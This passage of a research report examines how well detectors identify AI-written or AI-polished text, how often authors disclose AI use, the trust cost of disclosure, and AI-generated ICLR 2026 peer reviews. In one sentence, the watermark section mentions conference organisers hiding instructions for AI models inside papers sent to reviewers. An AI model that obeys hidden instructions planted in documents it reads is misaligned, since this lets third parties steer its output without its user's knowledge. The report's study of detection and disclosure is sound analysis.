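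Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improved. In their experiments, larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, produced text closer to human writing than smaller versions did. Their theorem still holds, but for fully generated prose, TV hasn't yet shrunk enough to make detection hard. A detector can catch 97% of generated texts while flagging almost no human ones only if TV is at least about 0.97, so today's models and people must still write very differently, at least in texts like those that Desai and colleagues collected.

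Polishing shrinks TV because the model starts from something a person wrote. If it only corrects a comma in the manager's comment, the result is a text she could easily have written herself. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) compared 273,420 AI-edited texts with human and generated ones on 14 measures of style. Generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than human texts, by about two standard deviations. Edited texts differed only slightly from their originals in vocabulary variety, and the style measures were much worse at distinguishing edited texts from human ones than from generated ones.

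A rule that permits AI only for polishing adds a second difficulty. It allows unaided and polished texts but prohibits generated ones. Lightly polished text looks like human writing, but heavy polishing replaces most of the wording and can make a text look generated. Permitted and prohibited texts therefore overlap in appearance, even if unaided and generated texts hardly do.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small TV makes detection hard only for a single short sample. Small differences accumulate over many texts from the same source, or over a longer text, which makes detection easier. They showed that if single texts differ at all, the TV between collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. The number of texts required grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV between single texts quadruples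 the number needed.

Combining evidence from many samples works well for a social media account that is either a bot or a person. It works less well for a reviewer who uses AI to polish one review and generate the next, because the simplest version of the result assumes independent samples from a single source. Co-written texts violate that assumption even within a single page. NeurIPS accumulated evidence in a similar way when it rejected position papers with many flagged passages.

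### A test on 50,156 peer reviews

Saha and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a polishing-only rule can be enforced. They began with 3,499 human reviews of 1,086 papers. An easier set of 18,122 AI-assisted reviews came from two older models, with one prompt for each level of help. A harder set of 26,535 came from five models, most of them newer, with at least four prompts per level. They also used software to disguise 2,000 AI-assisted reviews, which brought the total to 50,156.

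To give reviewers the benefit of the doubt, they counted only the label "AI" from Pangram and GPTZero as a flag and treated "mixed" as human. They also set the thresholds of the three open-source detectors so that none flagged any human review in a separate calibration set. The table gives the percentage of reviews flagged as AI, using the harder set for all the AI-assisted levels.

| Detector | Generated, basic prompt | Generated, elaborate prompt | Expanded from a person's key points | Polished | Human |
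|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.0 | 97.0 | 99.3 | 92.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPTZero | 96.0 | 95.8 | 89.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0 | 40.9 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Binoculars | 21.6 | 22.3 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Pangram detected 98.3% of the fully generated reviews and flagged none of the human ones. But it also labelled as AI 3.1% of the polished reviews, which complied with the rule. Saha and colleagues checked by hand that the polishing had added no new technical content to the flagged ones. LogLikelihood and Binoculars rarely flagged reviews wrongly, but they missed more than half of the generated reviews.

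A reviewer's risk of being flagged depended heavily on which model she used. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3-30B. When careless prompts let the model add content, Pangram labelled around 20% of the results as AI.

Saha and colleagues tried to improve detection by using information that editors have about peer reviews but general detectors don't use. Giving Fast-DetectGPT parts of the paper under review helped it catch slightly more AI-generated reviews, but it also flagged 9.5% of AI-polished ones. A classifier that compared each review with 45 AI-written reviews of the same paper wrongly flagged at least 4% of polished reviews. Another classifier, trained directly on reviews, wrongly flagged only 1.4%, but that rate rose to 11.5% when the reviews were polished by a model missing from the training data. Organisers can't know in advance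 which models reviewers will use.

The results may overstate Pangram's accuracy, because it could have trained on these old reviews. On the other hand, the polishing was artificial, and Pangram has since released versions 4 and 4.1. Version 4 isn't obviously safer for people who polish their writing with AI. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that version 4 flagged 54.6% of human essays after a model had made minor corrections. The study reduced Pangram's three labels to two, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 3.1%.

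Rewording a generated text also makes it harder to detect, though how much harder varies between detectors. A detector may therefore miss a reviewer who sets out to deceive and flag one who openly used AI to polish her draft.

### Wrongful accusations at a large conference

NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews. Suppose a conference of that size allows polishing, reviewers polish 30% of the reviews, and Pangram performs as it did for Saha and colleagues. The reliability of a flag would then depend on how many reviewers break the rule.

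| | If 20% of reviews are generated | If 2% are generated |
|---|---|---|
| Generated reviews | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| Generated reviews flagged (98.3%) | 14,745 | 1,475 |
| Polished reviews | 22,500 | 22,500 |
| Polished reviews flagged (3.1%) | 698 | 698 |
| Unaided reviews flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Wrongly accused, as a share of all flagged | About 5% | About a third |

The detector makes the same 698 mistakes in both cases. The organisers could use the total number of flags to tell roughly which case they were in, but they couldn't tell which reviews were wrongly flagged. If the rule reduces cheating, each flag becomes weaker evidence.

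GPTZero would do worse because it also flagged 1% of unaided reviews. If AI generated 2% of the reviews, GPTZero would flag about 1,437 correctly and about 1,275 wrongly, so nearly half of the accused reviewers would have complied.

### Training a detector to recognise polish

Perhaps detectors mistake polished text for generated text because they haven't been trained to tell the two apart. Huang and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the peer review experiment, tested this while building a detector for mathematical papers.

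Ordinary detectors handle mathematics badly because extracting text from a PDF garbles the formulas, which contain clues about who wrote them. On text extracted this way, Pangram 4 caught 69.4% of the prose passages that leading models had written for mathematical papers, but only 32.4% of the proofs. SnapJudge, which works from an image of the page, caught about 92% of the proofs with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

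The first detectors from Huang and colleagues could label a text only as human or AI, and they flagged between 17% and 42% of the polished reviews from the experiment by Saha and colleagues as AI. Huang and colleagues then trained new versions with a third label, AI-polished. On the harder set of reviews, the new SnapJudge labelled 0.4% of the polished reviews as generated while still detecting 96.5% of the generated and expanded ones. It labelled only 0.1% of polished proofs as generated, but it labelled 68.8% of them as unaided human work.

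If these error rates held in practice, a conference could almost enforce a polishing-only rule. But when the researchers ran their text and LaTeX versions of the new detector on recent arXiv papers, the detectors labelled at most 1.1% of passages as polished in any month, and up to 31.1% as generated. The 1.1% figure is hard to believe because polishing is such a common use of AI.

Huang and colleagues suggest that people's ordinary use of AI now goes beyond polishing. The detectors may instead have learned to recognise only the kind of polishing produced by the researchers' single prompt, and misclassified other kinds as generation. The arXiv results fit both explanations, and only the authors' writing records could show which is right. The public demonstration now counts AI-polished text as human.

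### Second-language writers

Research from 2023 onwards found that detectors flagged non-native English more often than native English. The usual explanation was that people writing in a second language use simpler sentences and fewer different words, which makes their prose predictable. But the groups compared also differed in what they wrote about and why.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 academic texts by non-native speakers, comparing each original with a version revised by a native speaker at an editing company. For texts from before ChatGPT, where practically every flag must be a mistake, false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for Log-rank.

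Improving the English didn't reliably reduce false positives. The editors' revisions cut MAGE's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The detectors were responding to style, but they differed in which styles they flagged. This makes it hard to advise a second-language author, since paying a human editor could raise or lower her risk of being falsely flagged.

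The study includes no texts by native speakers, so it doesn't measure how much worse second-language authors fare. It also leaves out Pangram and GPTZero, and one of its authors works for the editing company. Some of the worst results reflect badly chosen thresholds more than bad methods. A log-likelihood detector flagged 99.8% of the original manuscripts at its default setting. Saha and colleagues adjusted the threshold on theirs, and it flagged no human reviews but missed most of the generated ones.

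The old explanation for the bias may no longer hold for every detector. Shan and colleagues found that generated text has a more varied vocabulary than human text. A detector that relies on this difference would count a second-language author's limited vocabulary as evidence of human writing, though detectors that measure predictability could still flag the text.

Second-language authors also have more reason to use AI for polishing and translation, which puts them at risk of false flags regardless of how they write English. Saha and colleagues found that translation with a language model caused false flags about as often as polishing did. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope. If the hospital manager wrote her comment in Spanish and had a model translate it, an agency shouldn't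 treat a flag from that detector as evidence that the ideas weren't hers.

Detectors can be much worse in other languages. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) used 400 Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier. Originality.AI, a commercial detector, correctly identified 92% of them as human. After either of two models polished them at a 10% setting, it identified only 12% as human.

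### Watermarks

AI companies could make their models' writing easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. The watermark deliberately increases total variation (TV), a measure of how much the distributions of AI and human text differ. In a well-known scheme that Sadasivan and colleagues describe, before each new word, a secret rule uses the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The model favours green words, so anyone who knows the rule can check for the watermark by counting them.

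If half the vocabulary is green for each word, a person who doesn't know the lists will use about 100 green words in a 200-word comment. A watermarked comment might contain 140. Fewer than one in ten million unwatermarked comments would contain that many by chance, so a watermark can provide much stronger evidence than an ordinary detector.

Watermarking would require all the major providers to take part, because otherwise people who want to hide their AI use could choose a model without a watermark. Conference organisers can partly get around this by hiding instructions for AI models in the papers they send to reviewers. Rewording weakens a watermark, as it weakens other kinds of detection. Outsiders may also learn enough about a watermark's pattern to forge it, which could make a person's own writing look AI-generated.

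Even a perfect watermark wouldn't show whether someone had broken a polishing-only rule. A model that polishes a draft produces every word of the new version, and the watermark will be strong where it reworded freely and weak where it copied her sentences. The watermark would indicate roughly how much of the wording came from the model, but not who thought of the two-stage deadline. The machine-readable marks that EU law now requires of AI companies have the same limitation, since they identify a system's output and not the source of its ideas.

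A provider could instead store everything its model writes and let editors search for matches. If it also stored the user's drafts and instructions, it could show what the user had contributed. But Sadasivan and colleagues warn that keeping a searchable archive of users' conversations raises serious privacy concerns.

### Which rules a detector can support

Detectors are good enough to screen for ordinary English prose generated entirely by AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period that the study treats as free of AI text. A flag gives an editor good reason to question the author about the text or ask for a record of how it was written. If the rules allow AI polishing, the editor shouldn't punish the author on the basis of a flag alone.

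She should also ignore the "mixed" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero very rarely labelled pre-ChatGPT essays as AI, but that false positives rose when "mixed" results also counted as AI use.

| Rule | What a detector has to tell apart | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| No wholesale generation | Generated text from everything else | Screening, followed by questions to the author |
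| No AI at all, or a declaration of every use | Any AI use from none | Few false accusations of unaided writers, but most polishing escapes |
| Polishing only | Polished text from expanded or generated text | No penalties without other evidence |
| A declaration of substantive use only | AI's ideas from the author's | Not yet clear |

A complete ban is fairer to enforce than a rule that allows only polishing, because anyone flagged for AI-polished text has broken the ban. But Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews in the experiment by Saha and colleagues as human, so most people who broke a ban in this way would go undetected. A duty to declare every use has the same problem.

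The European Research Council lets reviewers use a secure local model to expand their bullet points, but Pangram labelled as AI 92.6% of the reviews that models had expanded from human key points. Under such a rule, a flag is very weak evidence about whether a reviewer did her own thinking.

New detectors try to identify whether a person or AI came up with a text's ideas. Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens, which ignores the wording and classifies a text from an outline of its points. Of the human texts that AI had reworded, IdeaLens classified 94.7% as human, compared with 43.8% for Pangram 4. It also flagged 68% of 50 stories that people had written in their own words from AI-generated outlines, which a detector based on wording should miss. Desai and colleagues got better results from Claude Fable 5.2, which correctly attributed the ideas to people in 99.3% of the sampled texts that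 combined human ideas with AI prose.

These results suggest that detectors may eventually help enforce rules about ideas. For now, an error rate of about 5% would be far too high to justify discipline, and even 0.7% would mean more than 150 wrongful accusations among the 22,500 polished reviews at the imaginary conference. Stories written from a complete AI outline are also easier to detect than a review in which a model supplied one of six criticisms.

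A convincing test would use reviews that people had actually polished with AI, along with writing records that show what each person drafted and what the model changed. The writers should include people working in a second language, and some of the models should be newer than the detector. For organisers to expect fewer than ten wrongful accusations among 22,500 polished reviews, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1 in 2,250. Testing about 6,750 polished reviews without a false flag would establish this with 95% confidence if the errors were independent, so the reviews would have to come from many different people.

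The researchers would also have to agree on what counts as polish. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose, including some texts in which the model typically changed only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a threshold. Because the definitions differed, the researchers didn't score Pangram on polished text.

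## Do writers disclose, and what does it cost them?

Even when a journal can't tell whether a particular author used AI, it can estimate how much AI writing it publishes and compare that with how many authors declare it. Most authors who use AI appear not to disclose it. The share who disclose depends heavily on where and how the journal asks.

### Estimating AI use across many texts

The usual method relies on words that models use more often than people do. Suppose the word "intricate" appears in 1% of the abstracts that people write and 5% of those that models write. If it appears in 1.8% of a journal's recent abstracts, the journal is probably publishing a mixture. Call the AI share α. Then

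0.018 = 0.05α + 0.01(1 − α)

which gives α = (0.018 − 0.01) / (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.2, so models wrote about 20% of the abstracts.

The word "intricate" is poor evidence that a model wrote any particular abstract. Out of 10,000 abstracts, models wrote 2,000, and 100 of those contain the word. People wrote the other 8,000, and 80 of those contain it. An editor who alleged AI writing in all 180 would be wrong about 80 of them.

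A single word can also become popular for reasons unrelated to AI, so researchers use many words at once. Each word gives a slightly different estimate of the share, so they use a method called maximum likelihood to find the share that makes all the observed counts together most probable.

The estimate depends on the two reference rates. If authors mostly use AI to polish, and "intricate" appears in 3% of polished abstracts, the same 1.8% means that authors used AI on 40% of the abstracts. If people have picked the word up from their reading and now use it in 1.2% of their own abstracts, the estimated share of generated abstracts falls to about 16%. An estimate of 20% could also mean either that a fifth of authors generated their whole abstracts or that every author generated about a fifth of the text.

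The words that models use unusually often change too. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) tracked 31 such words across 1.8 million engineering articles. In 2025 they appeared in abstracts about twice as often as their earlier trend predicted. But between the first and second halves of that year, "showcase" fell by 34% and "paradigm" rose by 78%, so a count of either word alone would have been a misleading measure of AI use. The paper also tracked four equally formal words that models aren't known to overuse, such as "moreover" and "holistic". Together they became 16% rarer than expected, which makes it unlikely that academic prose was simply getting more formal.

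### Journal policies and AI use

He and Bu (2025) used the mixture method to estimate AI use from the adjectives in 5.2 million abstracts from 5,114 leading journals. Their study, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy in January 2025, and nearly all of those policies allowed AI use if authors declared it. Estimated AI use rose steeply after 2022, about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one.

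This result is less damning than the paper's title suggests. Only 27 of the journals banned AI outright. A rule requiring authors to declare AI use gives them no reason to use less of it unless they expect the declaration to hurt them. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so a journal that adopted one in late 2024 counts as having had it throughout.

Their count of disclosures is a better test of disclosure rules. Of 75,172 full papers published since 2023, they found 76 (about 0.1%) that disclosed AI writing help. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in the first quarter of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but estimated AI use was still about 40 times as high, at roughly 17%.

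He and Bu think disclosure may be rising because policies are slowly persuading some authors. But in their data, two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of journals had one, which is roughly the share expected if policies made no difference.

At these rates, a reader learns almost nothing from a missing disclosure statement. If 17.2% of papers involved AI and 0.43% included a disclosure statement, 16.8% of the papers without one involved AI.

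### Why disclosure rates run from 0.1% to 64%

Other researchers have found far more disclosure than He and Bu did.

| Study | Texts | Where the researchers looked | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Papers in leading journals since 2023 | Mainly methods and acknowledgements | 0.1% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | *JAMA Network Open* articles, January 2022 to March 2025 | Acknowledgements | 0.2% |
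| Perlis and colleagues | Submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals, September 2023 to May 2025 | Submission form | 2.7% |
| Cokyasar | Engineering articles, 2025 | Whole text except references | 3.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | Submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals, April to November 2024 | Submission form | 5.7% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | Paper or submission checklist | 40% |
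| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | Paper | 64% |

Disclosure rates differ between studies partly because the studies sample different publishers. Cokyasar drew 12,866 full texts at random, including subscription articles, and found that 7.0% of Elsevier's 2025 articles carried a disclosure statement, compared with 2.2% at the open-access publisher MDPI and 1.4% at both Wiley and IEEE. The American Chemical Society's articles had none. Without Elsevier, the overall rate fell from 3.7% to 1.3%. Elsevier asks authors for a separate declaration, and Cokyasar concludes that the rate largely reflects where authors are asked to disclose. The study by He and Bu relied on papers that could be downloaded automatically, which are mostly open access, so it probably included few of Elsevier's subscription articles. It also averaged over more than two years, beginning when hardly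 anyone disclosed.

The measured disclosure rate also depends on what counts as disclosure. Cokyasar read every stored document that the software flagged and counted an article only if it stated that its authors had used an AI tool on the text. Among articles published after ChatGPT's release, 1.7% met this test. Counting every article that mentioned a language model in the body would have raised the rate to 3.7%, but these articles often mentioned one because the research was about it.

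Where researchers look for disclosures can greatly affect how many they find, as two studies of the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* show. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) searched the acknowledgements of 7,251 published articles for the names of well-known models and found that 15 articles, or 0.2%, acknowledged AI help with the writing. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) counted answers to a question that every submitting author had to answer, and at the same journal 4.1% declared AI use.

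The two figures measure slightly different things. The first includes articles from 2022, when ChatGPT was unavailable for most of the year, and excluding them would raise it to about 0.3%. The second covers every use of AI, but editing or drafting made up about 58% of the reported reasons across the 13 journals. If that share held at *JAMA Network Open*, about 2.4% of its submissions declared writing help, which is still about eight times the published rate. Some authors may have declared AI use on the form but not in the article, where readers would have seen it.

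*Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* suggests that authors may underreport their AI use even when they are required to disclose it. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues studied submissions to the BMJ Group after it began requiring authors to disclose and describe any AI use. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 of 25,114 submissions (5.7%), and in 87% of those they said that they used it to improve the writing. The study contrasts this rate with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said that they used AI.

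Researchers probably do underreport their AI use, but the surveys exaggerate the gap. The surveys cover any use of AI by a researcher, while the disclosure form covers a single manuscript. Someone who used AI on one paper in five could truthfully answer yes to the survey and no on four of the five forms. The person filling in the form may also not know whether their coauthors used AI, since the BMJ papers had nearly nine authors on average.

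The American Association for Cancer Research ran a detector on its own submissions. The detector flagged 23% of abstracts submitted in 2024 but only 0.22% of those submitted from 2021 to September 2022 (Evanko and Di Natale, *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*), so false positives can't account for much of the 23%. Fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI, although the publisher required them to, according to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). The detector couldn't distinguish generated text from translated or edited text, so some authors who didn't disclose may have used AI only to correct their English.

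The two computer science conferences are the outliers. ICLR encouraged authors to disclose AI use in a separate section of the paper, and EMNLP, a conference on language processing, let them use either the paper or a checklist. But the JAMA Network and BMJ Group journals also asked directly, and authors declared AI use in fewer than 6% of submissions in each study, so the form of the question can't explain the whole difference. Timing explains some of it, because the BMJ data end in 2024 and ICLR's papers date from late 2025. Computer scientists also work with these tools and may be less embarrassed to disclose using them.

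Many of their statements contained little information. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey, 71% of researchers wanted authors to state that they took responsibility for AI-assisted work, but only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements included this. The statement that appeared word for word in 95 ICLR papers did include it. Those 95 copies make up less than 1% of the ICLR statements, so they hardly affect the 64%, but the repeated wording is a reason not to treat that figure as a measure of honesty.

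### Does disclosure lower trust?

In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann tested what happens to people who admit using AI. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona, where both work. In one, described in Glessmer's (2025) notes on the paper, students read about a professor's grading. Some were told that the professor had used AI, some that a teaching assistant had helped, and some nothing about help. The teaching assistant is a useful comparison because students might dislike a professor handing off grading to anyone, not only to AI.

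The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that disclosing AI use lowered students' trust in a professor by 16%, investors' trust in a firm that disclosed it in advertisements by 18%, and clients' trust in graphic designers by 20%. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or required, and even among people who often used AI themselves, though people who liked technology reacted less strongly. It fell further when a third party exposed the AI use.

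Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty for disclosure to people's expectation that a person will do this kind of work. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), found that participants saw someone who disclosed AI use as behaving less typically, then as less committed to the job, and then as less authentic. If the penalty starts with behaviour that seems untypical, it should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, but Schilke and Reimann say it is still unclear whether it will.

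None of the three jobs above is much like writing a research paper. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, came closer by asking 69 people with machine learning expertise to rate abstracts. The researchers took 150 papers from before ChatGPT and used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to produce two more abstracts for each, one by editing the original and one from the rest of the paper. Each participant rated one original, one edited and one generated abstract, all from different papers. About half the participants knew how each abstract had been written. The others had to guess, and got 35 of 98 right, about the same as chance.

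The table gives average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who were told |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by a model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Generated by a model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Readers who knew that a model had edited an abstract trusted it about as much as readers trusted an abstract they knew was written entirely by a human, and considerably more than readers did when they weren't told how the abstract was written. This looks like the opposite of the transparency dilemma, but the study is small, and its significance tests compare each group's average with zero rather than comparing the groups with each other.

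The guessing group is also a poor proxy for people reading a paper with no disclosure statement. Akpinar and colleagues asked these participants how likely it was that AI had been involved, which was likely to make them suspicious. When an author doesn't disclose AI use, readers usually don't think about whether AI was involved.

The experiments also differed in what they measured: Schilke and Reimann asked about trust in a person, while Akpinar and colleagues asked about trust in a text and the research behind it. An experiment by Rae, which Akpinar and colleagues cite, suggests that this difference matters, because an AI label didn't change how much readers trusted the quality of a text but made them think the writer less qualified and less hard-working. An author applying for a job may care more about how readers judge her than about whether they believe her abstract.

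No experiment appears to have tested disclosure in public comments or expert statements. The closest is *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news writing that compared detailed disclosures of AI use with one-line ones. Only the detailed version lowered readers' trust, measured both by a questionnaire and by how often they chose to subscribe. Both versions made readers more likely to check the article's sources. Yet about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version, so writers may lose more trust by giving the disclosure most readers want.

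More checking could help an agency. If the hospital manager disclosed that a model had expanded her notes, and an official then phoned to ask about the nine days, the agency would get better evidence and she would lose ten minutes. She would lose more if the official instead gave her comment less weight, and nobody has measured how often that would happen.

### Why writers stay silent

Much of what has been said about why authors don't disclose AI use is guesswork. He and Bu suggested that authors may not know the rules, may be unsure which uses count, or may fear for their reputations, but they studied papers and didn't ask any authors. Grove's report on their study, *Fear of stigma blamed*, put the last of these reasons in its headline. RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, likewise says some authors avoid disclosure because they fear a biased review or aren't familiar with disclosing.

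Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which the reasons for not disclosing included having decided for themselves that the use was appropriate, and regarding AI use as normal. In *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, a later reply to a reader, the JAMA Network researchers put the highest disclosure rate at 6% and similarly suggested that authors differ about which uses they should disclose.

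People may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they were afraid of being found out, so these answers probably understate how common that fear is. The distinction still matters to editors, because an author who thinks her AI use is too trivial to mention may need only a clearer question, while one who fears a worse review needs some protection against it.

He and Bu call authors' behaviour a "cautious approach". Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, rejected that phrase in an interview for Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. "I would describe it as a lie," he said, comparing it to hiding a conflict of interest. Calling it a lie is fair when an author ticks "no" on a form after generating her discussion section, but harsh when her journal exempts light editing and she only had a model fix her English. Glynn wants to abolish such exemptions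 because nobody can say where light editing ends, which in effect concedes that some authors are confused.

### When silence pays

Suppose that disclosing costs a writer c, in lost trust or a worse chance of acceptance. If she says nothing, she pays nothing unless someone catches her, which happens with probability p and costs her S. Her expected cost from silence is pS. If she cares only about these costs, silence pays when

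pS < c

or, put another way, when p is smaller than c/S.

Schilke and Reimann found that writers lose more trust when their AI use is exposed (S) than when they disclose it (c). But if they lose twice as much, staying silent still loses them less trust on average whenever the risk of exposure is below 50%.

The risk is far lower for writing that AI has only polished. In the experiment by Saha and colleagues, Pangram labelled 3.1% of polished peer reviews as AI. If the same rate applied to papers, and a journal ran the detector on every paper and punished every flag, the penalty (S) would still have to be more than 32 times the loss from disclosing (c) to deter concealment. An author who generated her whole paper would run a larger risk, since Pangram catches nearly all fully generated text, but only if someone checks. If the journal checks one paper in ten and acts on half the flags, her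 chance of being punished (p) is about 5%, and S has to be about 20 times c.

The hospital manager has even less to fear. Unless the agency has asked about AI use, she breaks no rule by not disclosing it, so S is only her embarrassment if an official finds out.

By these numbers, almost nobody should disclose, yet 64% of ICLR papers did, even though the conference didn't strictly enforce its rule. One explanation is that many researchers would rather be honest even if it puts them at a disadvantage. One could account for this by adding a term g for the discomfort of concealment, so that writers benefit from silence only when pS + g < c.

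Another explanation is that for many of these authors c was close to zero or negative. Nearly all the ICLR statements mentioned using AI for editing, which few readers mind, and almost half listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI. Such a list may reassure a suspicious reviewer. An author whose hypothesis came from a model would have had much more to lose. If so, disclosure rules mostly produce statements from people with little to disclose, but confirming this would require knowing what the authors who disclosed nothing had done.

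Disclosure also harms a writer less as more people do it. When only one paper in a thousand carries a statement, its author stands out, and readers may compare her with colleagues who they wrongly assume used no AI. This could keep the disclosure rate at 0.1% in one field and 64% in another even if the researchers in both were equally honest.

### Changing the costs

Editors can reduce the penalty for disclosing AI use by asking every author for a statement. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal now require an explicit AI statement in every published paper. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) states that there should be no "penalty" for using AI. The editors can follow that principle in their own decisions, but they can't guarantee that reviewers or readers will. Hiding the statement until the journal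 has accepted the paper would also keep reviewers from penalizing authors for it.

Some of the penalty writers face may have nothing to do with disclosure. Evanko and Di Natale found that editors rejected manuscripts with AI text much more often before peer review, wherever the authors worked. This may be because weaker papers contain more AI text. But if editors are reacting to the prose itself, a writer who uses AI text faces part of the penalty whether or not she discloses, and c is smaller than she thinks.

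Raising p, the chance of exposure, is harder because better detectors help little with polished text. Journals could ask a random sample of authors for their writing records, as NeurIPS did for its borderline position papers. The risk also adds up over a career. An author with a 2% chance of exposure on each paper has a 45% chance of being exposed at least once over 30 papers, if the risks are independent. Published papers also stay online, where people can check them with later detectors.

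The most defensible way for a journal to raise S is to ask every author about AI use and punish false answers rather than the use itself. But heavy penalties are dangerous while detectors make mistakes, because some authors who answered truthfully will be punished.

None of this shows how large c is in practice, but a journal or conference could find out with an experiment. It would ask every author the same questions about AI use and decide at random whether reviewers saw the answers. Among papers whose authors declared AI use, any difference in scores or acceptance between the two groups would be the penalty for disclosure during review. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 25% to 22%, the organisers would need about 3,100 such papers in each group. ICLR 2026 had 12,577 papers with statements, which is more than enough. The BMJ journals had 1,431 in about eight months,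 so they would need to run the experiment for about three years, or less if disclosure rises.

The same organisers could test whether fear of reviewers stops authors from disclosing AI use by telling a random half of them, before they answer, that reviewers will never see the statement. If more of that half declared AI use, and the mixture method found the same amount of AI writing in both halves, the promise of secrecy would explain the difference. If both halves declared AI use at the same rate, fear of reviewers would probably not be the main problem, and the organisers would do better to work on the wording of the question.

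## What undisclosed AI writing has done to peer review

ICLR 2026 asked reviewers as well as authors to disclose any use of AI. Reviewers could use a model to correct their spelling and grammar, but a reviewer who had it write the whole review might breach the conference's code of ethics by presenting an outside opinion as her own and by sharing a confidential paper.

### The scan of 75,800 reviews

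When the reviews came out in November 2025, authors began posting suspicious ones online. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* collects several. One reviewer complained of "too much empty space", probably because a model had failed to read the figures. Another pasted in a model's output, including its opening remark to the user. The researcher Graham Neubig offered a bounty for an analysis of all the reviews, and the AI-detection company Pangram took it up.

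In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) reports that Pangram labelled 15,899 reviews (21%) fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. These results were worse than most anecdotes suggested. A year earlier, such a scan would have been much less reliable. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that a commercial detector caught only 59% of reviews written by GPT-4o when set to wrongly flag 5% of human reviews.

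As a control, Pangram scanned ICLR reviews from 2022 and labelled none of them fully AI-generated, but this did not test how it labels reviews polished or expanded with AI. Saha and colleagues found that the same detector labelled about 3% of polished reviews as AI and more than 90% of expanded ones.

Polishing therefore can't have inflated the 21% by much. If reviewers had polished 30% of the ICLR reviews, false flags would add about one percentage point. Expansion could matter far more. If a reviewer read the paper, wrote ten bullet points and had a model turn them into paragraphs, the review would probably be among the 15,899. This seems to be common. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers at ICML, another large machine learning conference. Of the reviewers ICML had allowed limited AI use, 22.8% said they had used a model to expand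 notes into full text. The 21% may be about right for reviews in which a model wrote most of the sentences, but it is probably too high for reviews in which a model judged the paper.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found 58 public comments in which authors complained that a particular review was AI-generated. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews fully AI-generated. However, Pangram's results were public, so some authors may have looked up their reviews before complaining.

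Fifty complaints is also very few for 15,899 flagged reviews. Authors could also complain in private, but may not have wanted to. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) asks why anyone would report an AI review when such reviews tend to be favourable.

### How ICLR responded

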